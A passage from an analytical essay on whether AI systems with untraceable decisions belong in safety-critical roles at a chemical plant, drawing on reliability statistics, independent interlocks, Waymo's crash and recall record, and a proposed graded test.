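Functional safety engineers would concentrate on the interlock. Suppose the AI system operates the valve ten times a day, and one command in 10,000 would release gas onto someone working on the pipe. A separate interlock would have to block such a command about once every 2.7 years. If the interlock only just met SIL 2, it would fail 1 time in 100, and a dangerous command would get through about once every 270 years.

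If the AI system were less reliable and one command in 1,000 were dangerous, the interlock would have to act almost four times a year. Engineers would have to assess it under the standard's limits for frequently used functions, which are set in dangerous failures per hour. The calculation also fails if the AI system can change the permit records that the interlock reads, because one error could then cause both the dangerous command and the failure to block it.

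## Should a system whose decisions cannot be traced be excluded?

The rules that keep some kinds of AI out of safety functions don't depend on whether investigators could reconstruct a decision. Perhaps they should. The argument for excluding untraceable systems goes like this:

1. People who do safety-critical work must learn from failures, so that the same failure doesn't hurt someone else.
2. To learn from a failure, they have to find its causes.
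3. To find its causes, they have to recover the path from input to action.
4. If a system leaves no recoverable path, its failures therefore go uncorrected.
5. So such a system should not do safety-critical work.

Published versions of this argument usually focus on whether a system can be explained rather than whether its decisions are recorded. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a lack of transparency as a "limiting or even disqualifying factor" where one wrong decision could endanger someone's life. Any large neural network might fail that standard. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), more accurate models also tend to be harder to interpret, so a ban on models that nobody can interpret could force the chemical plant to use a less accurate one. A traceability requirement avoids this problem, because recording a model's inputs and outputs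 doesn't make it less accurate.

### Where the argument is too strong

The duty to learn from failures is hard to dispute, but it applies to the plant as a whole. It doesn't require every component to be traceable if staff can learn enough from the other components.

People can also fix some problems without finding the full cause. Uber never established why its test car kept changing its label for the pedestrian in Tempe, but it made such changes less dangerous by having the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The chemical plant could switch off its AI system after the leak, which would stop that system from making another mistake. But if the outdated isolation procedure stayed in the document store, the next system might use it too.

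Investigators can sometimes find a fault without tracing how the system reached its original decision. They could test the plant's system on 1,000 invented cases and discover that it often ignores work permits. But they wouldn't know whether it ignored one on the day of the accident, and the plant might fix the permit problem without fixing the real cause.

People may still correct an untraceable system's failures by guesswork or by removing the system, but they have trouble telling whether a correction dealt with the right fault. Traceability doesn't guarantee that a correction will work either. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo's driverless taxis kept passing stopped school buses, and that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed a remedy.

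Another argument for exclusion depends on what managers can foresee. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that using an opaque system may be negligent if its unpredictability is likely to have dangerous results that users can foresee. After one unexplained leak, the plant's managers know that their system can endanger a worker but not what triggers the danger, so they would find it hard to call a second leak unforeseeable. This argument is more modest because it is against continuing to use the system without extra protection, rather than against using it at all.

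### Human decisions are hard to trace too

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a 2019 paper in which Zerilli and colleagues argue that there may be a double standard. Critics demand a high level of explanation from machines, although people's explanations of their own decisions sometimes fall short of it. For example, no log records what the plant supervisor thought during the nine seconds before the approval, and the reason the supervisor gives afterwards may be sincere but wrong. If hidden reasoning were enough to disqualify a decision-maker, the plant would have to exclude the supervisor too.

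Investigators can question a supervisor who was there and remembers some of what happened. They can compare the supervisor's answers with the stored image of the screen and with what colleagues say. They may also learn something that nobody thought to log, for example that everyone on the shift treats a "normal" status light as permission to go ahead. A language model normally has no memory of the original decision, so investigators cannot question it in the same way.

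A supervisor who learns that a valve should have stayed shut because of a permit on its pipe will probably be careful with permits on other pipes. Engineers can change a model's instructions or retrain it, but they have to test whether the lesson carries over to other cases and whether the change has made the model worse at anything else.

The biggest difference between an AI system and a person is that many copies of the system can fail in the same way. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If one human driver had made these mistakes, thousands of others would not have needed correcting.

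Suppose 200 plants use the same AI model, each gets ten recommendations a day, and one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous. A single plant would see a dangerous recommendation about once every 2.7 years and might dismiss it as a fluke, but the 200 plants together would see one every five days. The vendor could recognise the pattern only if the plants kept comparable records and shared them. It could then correct every copy of the model at once, which is impossible with 200 supervisors.

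Despite their differences, people and AI systems can both give a false account of a decision, and in both cases investigators learn a lot from a record of what the decision-maker saw and did. Aviation regulators required cockpit microphones because crews' decisions were hard to trace. The double standard of demanding more traceability from AI systems than from people is therefore a better reason to record human decisions more carefully than to exempt AI systems from recording.

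Another option is to accept the opacity and rely on training the system's users. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which discusses military systems, calls this approach "humans as handlers" and proposes a trust-based framework for training and use. It concedes that users cannot be completely confident how an opaque system will behave. At the plant, supervisors could practise on hundreds of past cases, including ones the system got wrong, to learn when to doubt it. This would be worth doing in any case, but the next model update could make what they learned outdated without their noticing.

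### A good record of outcomes

Another objection is that results matter more than records. If a system hurts far fewer people than the alternative, it seems perverse to reject it because nobody can reconstruct how its rare mistakes happened.

Waymo has the best-known evidence of this kind. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, which comes to roughly 180 crashes over the whole distance instead of 1,020. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and adjusts the human figure for location and for crashes that people don't report to the police.

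Outside researchers got a similar result from a smaller sample. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American research institute funded by car insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. There is little doubt that Waymo's cars have been much safer than human drivers on the city streets where they operate.

However, this record comes from a system whose decisions can be traced. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a review of 78 serious crashes, based on reports Waymo filed with the federal regulator. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. One crash began when a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways drove onto one and stopped in a lane, which the reviewers could attribute to a routing error. Waymo's results may be good partly because its engineers can investigate crashes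 like this one.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways. California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure, although similar incidents in May had already led to corrective actions. The regulator called the freeway operation an "imminent hazard", which is compatible with an excellent record on city streets. Waymo itself decides whether its cars are safe enough before it releases a version of the software, using a safety case rather than the crash data.

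### How many hours without a failure?

An outcome record works best for harm that happens often enough to measure. Even with 271 million miles, Waymo doesn't yet have enough data to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Emergency shutdown systems at chemical plants are even harder to judge by outcomes, because they seldom have to act and a single failure can be a disaster.

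A short calculation shows how much evidence is necessary. Suppose that a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is *e*^(−λ*n*). This chance is 5% when λ*n* is about 3, so after *n* hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that:

λ < 3/*n*

Showing that the rate is below one failure in ten million hours requires 30 million hours (3 × 10,000,000) without a failure. The table gives the time this takes for several targets.

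| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | One system running nonstop | 1,000 identical systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| Below 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| Below 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Below 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

For comparison, if Waymo's cars averaged 15 miles an hour, 271 million miles would take them about 18 million hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that the target in the last row is a common requirement for catastrophic failures in airliners.

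They reached a similar conclusion by a different method. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of a failure within the next 1,000 hours and a 91% chance of one within the next 10,000. Starting with a high opinion of the program improves these figures, but then most of the confidence comes from the opinion rather than the test. A vendor's past successes don't help much either. If its previous nine products all met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the tenth a 10/11, or 91%, chance of meeting its own, which is far too low for an emergency shutdown system.

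### Why an update may reset the count

The calculation assumes that the system stays the same. Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, objects that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the miles in its record.

An update that fixes one fault can introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain high confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. Engineers who change only the colour of a button can reasonably count the hours the software ran before the change as evidence of its reliability. But nobody has a good measure of how similar two versions of a program are, and for a language model, even a small change to the prompt could affect many recommendations.

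If a vendor replaces its model every three months, 1,000 plants running it nonstop would accumulate about 2.2 million hours per version. Even with no failures, this would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 730,000 hours. To demonstrate a rate below one in ten million hours, the vendor would have to keep the same model for more than three years or justify counting hours from earlier versions.

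Testing and fixing also become less productive as a program improves. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Engineers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In an earlier study of some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time.

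Engineers can therefore seldom establish from outcomes alone that a safety function is reliable enough. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 itself recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate through statistical testing. A trace doesn't supply the missing hours, but it does let investigators learn more from each failure or near miss, which is valuable when there are so few.

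Outcomes can be enough evidence when a system only needs to be moderately dependable. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where people are known to be quite prone to failure, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. A good record is a strong argument for using a system, even one whose individual decisions are hard to trace, if injuries are common, the software version stays fixed, and someone reliably notices failures.

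### An independent safeguard

An untraceable system may be acceptable if something else prevents its mistakes from hurting anyone. At the plant, the interlock tied to the permit system could do this. Engineers can understand the interlock completely, and if it blocks a bad command, nobody breathes in gas.

Putting safety-critical functions into simple, separate subsystems is a long-established way of dealing with complicated software. Littlewood and Strigini recommend it, and they want safety monitors to be as independent as possible of the main controls. They cite British guidelines for nuclear power that don't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Plants that need a lower risk have to add separate protection.

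Littlewood and John Rushby, a computer scientist, later worked out how to calculate the benefit for certain designs. As *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains, the architecture leads to a formula that any engineer can evaluate with simple arithmetic. Applied to the plant, the idea would look like this:

*P*(dangerous command gets through) ≤ *p* × *f*

Here *p* is the chance that a command from the AI system is dangerous, and *f* is the chance that the interlock's design contains any fault. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *f* is 1 in 100, at most 1 command in 100,000 is dangerous and gets through. The formula assumes that a faulty interlock would let every dangerous command through, so engineers don't have to show that the two systems fail on different occasions. But *f* is an expert's judgement, which is believable only if the interlock is simple enough to check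 thoroughly. The expert's doubts about the two systems must also be unrelated, and engineers must add the risk of broken hardware separately.

The safeguard really does contain the AI system if it meets these conditions:

- It covers every serious harm that the AI system could cause. An interlock tied to work permits does nothing for a passer-by who has no permit.
- There is a safe state, and the safeguard can reach it in time. A valve can stay shut, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.
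- The AI system can't switch off the safeguard, change its limits or edit the records it uses.
- The safeguard gets its information from a separate source.

The last condition is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose the plant adds an automatic check that keeps the valve shut if gas is above 10 parts per million, but the check reads the same gas summary as the AI system. If the summary doesn't show that a detector has stopped reporting, both will fail together, even if the check runs on a different computer and comes from a different vendor. The check needs its own connection to the detectors, and it needs to keep the valve shut when a reading is missing.

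Even separate data may not be enough if both systems tend to fail in the same situations. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Suppose two checks each miss 1 unsafe situation in 100. If their failures were unrelated, they would both miss 1 in 10,000. But if 1 unsafe situation in 200 is so confusing that both checks always miss it, they both miss at least 1 in 200, which is 50 times as many. A second language model is therefore a poor safeguard for the first. An interlock that only checks whether a permit exists is better because it doesn't have to interpret the situation.

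This objection succeeds where the conditions hold. The plant can use the interlock's own log to track how often the AI system issues bad commands, and it can withdraw the system if they become more frequent, even if nobody can explain any one of them. The supervisor's nine-second approval doesn't count as this kind of safeguard.

### Choosing between two shutdown systems

Sometimes the system in question is the last safeguard. Suppose a group of chemical plants must choose between two emergency shutdown systems, one traceable and one not. Over 20 years, ten people would die with the traceable system at its present level of performance, and six with the untraceable one. Assume these figures are certain.

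The strongest argument for the untraceable system is that it would save four more lives. Traceability is valuable mainly because it prevents deaths, so it makes little sense to accept extra deaths to have it. An explanation of the accident may comfort a victim's family, but most people would consider their own survival more important. The plants might also learn in other ways, such as by studying leaks that the system handled well.

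The best case for the traceable system is that it can improve. Ten deaths in 20 years is 0.5 a year, and six is 0.3 a year. If investigators learn enough from failures to cut the traceable system's death rate by 10% each year, the total over 20 years is:

0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) / 0.1 ≈ 4.4 deaths

This is fewer than six. With an improvement of 5% a year, the total would be 6.4, so the traceable system would be slightly worse. The two systems would be equal at an improvement of just under 6% a year. The traceable system would also leave the plants in a better position after a death, because with the untraceable one they would have to either shut down every site or accept that the same thing might happen again.

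The untraceable system would be the right choice if the figures were certain and neither system could improve. But this conclusion depends mostly on the figures being certain. Over ten years, the plants would expect five deaths with the traceable system and three with the untraceable one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before installation, they would have even less evidence. A manager who is told that an untraceable shutdown system would save lives should ask what evidence supports the claim.

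Plants rarely have to choose between a better system and a traceable one, because they can often make the better system traceable by keeping fuller records, without having to understand the model. If a vendor refuses to hand over logs, they can negotiate or buy from someone else. They have to choose only if recording is technically impossible or would make the system worse at its job, for example by delaying a shutdown that has to happen within milliseconds.

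### A graded test

A blanket ban on untraceable systems would exclude some that are harmless or well contained. Al-Refai and colleagues propose that AI agents in critical systems should eventually have something like the graded certification used in aviation and the car industry, where stricter requirements apply to more dangerous functions. The test below applies this idea to traceability. It is a synthesis of the arguments above and Mahale's levels of record-keeping, and no regulator has adopted it. It asks four questions:

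1. **Severity:** could a wrong action, or a failure to act, kill or seriously injure someone?
2. **Reversibility:** would people have time to notice the mistake and undo it before anyone got hurt?
3. **Independent safeguards:** would separate protection, with its own data, prevent the harm even if the AI system were wrong?
4. **Achievable trace:** what could investigators actually do with the records from this workplace?

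On Mahale's scale, L0 means general monitoring, L1 means recovering the steps behind one decision, L2 means replaying it with one step changed, and L3 means defending a finding about the cause when it is challenged.

| Situation | L0 | L1 | L2 or L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, or a mistake that people can undo in time | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Serious harm that people can't undo, with an independent safeguard | Restrict | Restrict | Allow |
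| Serious harm that people can't undo, without an independent safeguard | Exclude | Exclude | Restrict |

"Allow" means traceability is no reason to limit the system, although the system must still meet every other applicable safety rule. "Restrict" means the plant may use the system only under written conditions that the plant can enforce. If the system has a safeguard, these conditions would limit it to actions the safeguard covers.

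The bottom row has the strictest requirement, a minimum of L2. With no safeguard, the next failure could kill someone, so investigators need to test whether they have found the right cause, which they can't do at L1. No company has yet tried to meet Mahale's full requirements, so requiring L2 would currently exclude most AI systems from this row. Someone who puts more weight on outcomes could reasonably accept L1.

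A strong outcome record could justify using an untraceable system if the harm is frequent enough to measure, the system has not changed since the record was collected and will not change in use, and outsiders have checked the figures. A shutdown system that acts once a year would almost never qualify, because it produces too few outcomes to measure.

### Three versions of the plant's system

Whether to exclude an AI system whose decisions cannot be traced depends on what the system does and what surrounds it, so the same language model could be acceptable in one part of a plant and not in another.

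| | Opens valves itself | Recommends opening valves | Points out silent detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Gas could kill someone working on the pipe | Gas could kill someone working on the pipe | A false warning wastes a technician's time |
| Reversibility | None once someone has breathed in the gas | None once someone has breathed in the gas | Staff can check the detector and dismiss the warning |
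| Independent safeguard | None | An interlock reads the permit system directly | Ordinary alarms and inspections continue |
| Achievable trace | L0: the vendor keeps error codes and monthly totals | L1: the plant stores every step from the readings to the valve | L0: the plant counts warnings |
| Result | Exclude | Restrict | Allow |

The plant could make the version that opens valves acceptable, with restrictions, by adding an interlock that covers every dangerous command. If the plant improved only its records, they would have to reach L2.

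If the plant uses the version that recommends, it should limit the system to pipes that nobody can approach without a permit, because the interlock protects only permit holders. It should also review every change to the model, the prompt or the document store before use. If an engineer later simplified the wiring by routing the interlock's permit data through the AI system, the interlock would no longer be an independent safeguard, and the system would move to the bottom row of the test, where L1 isn't enough.

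The version that points out silent detectors is acceptable because staff would inspect the detectors anyway. But if the warnings prove reliable over time, a manager might cut the inspections to save money, and a missed warning could then leave a faulty detector in place for weeks. The plant should repeat the test whenever it removes a check that the AI system was only meant to supplement.

Restrictions also need a plan for when the records fail. If the log stops working, the version that makes recommendations should stop making them, and supervisors should return valves to service using the written procedure until the log is running again.
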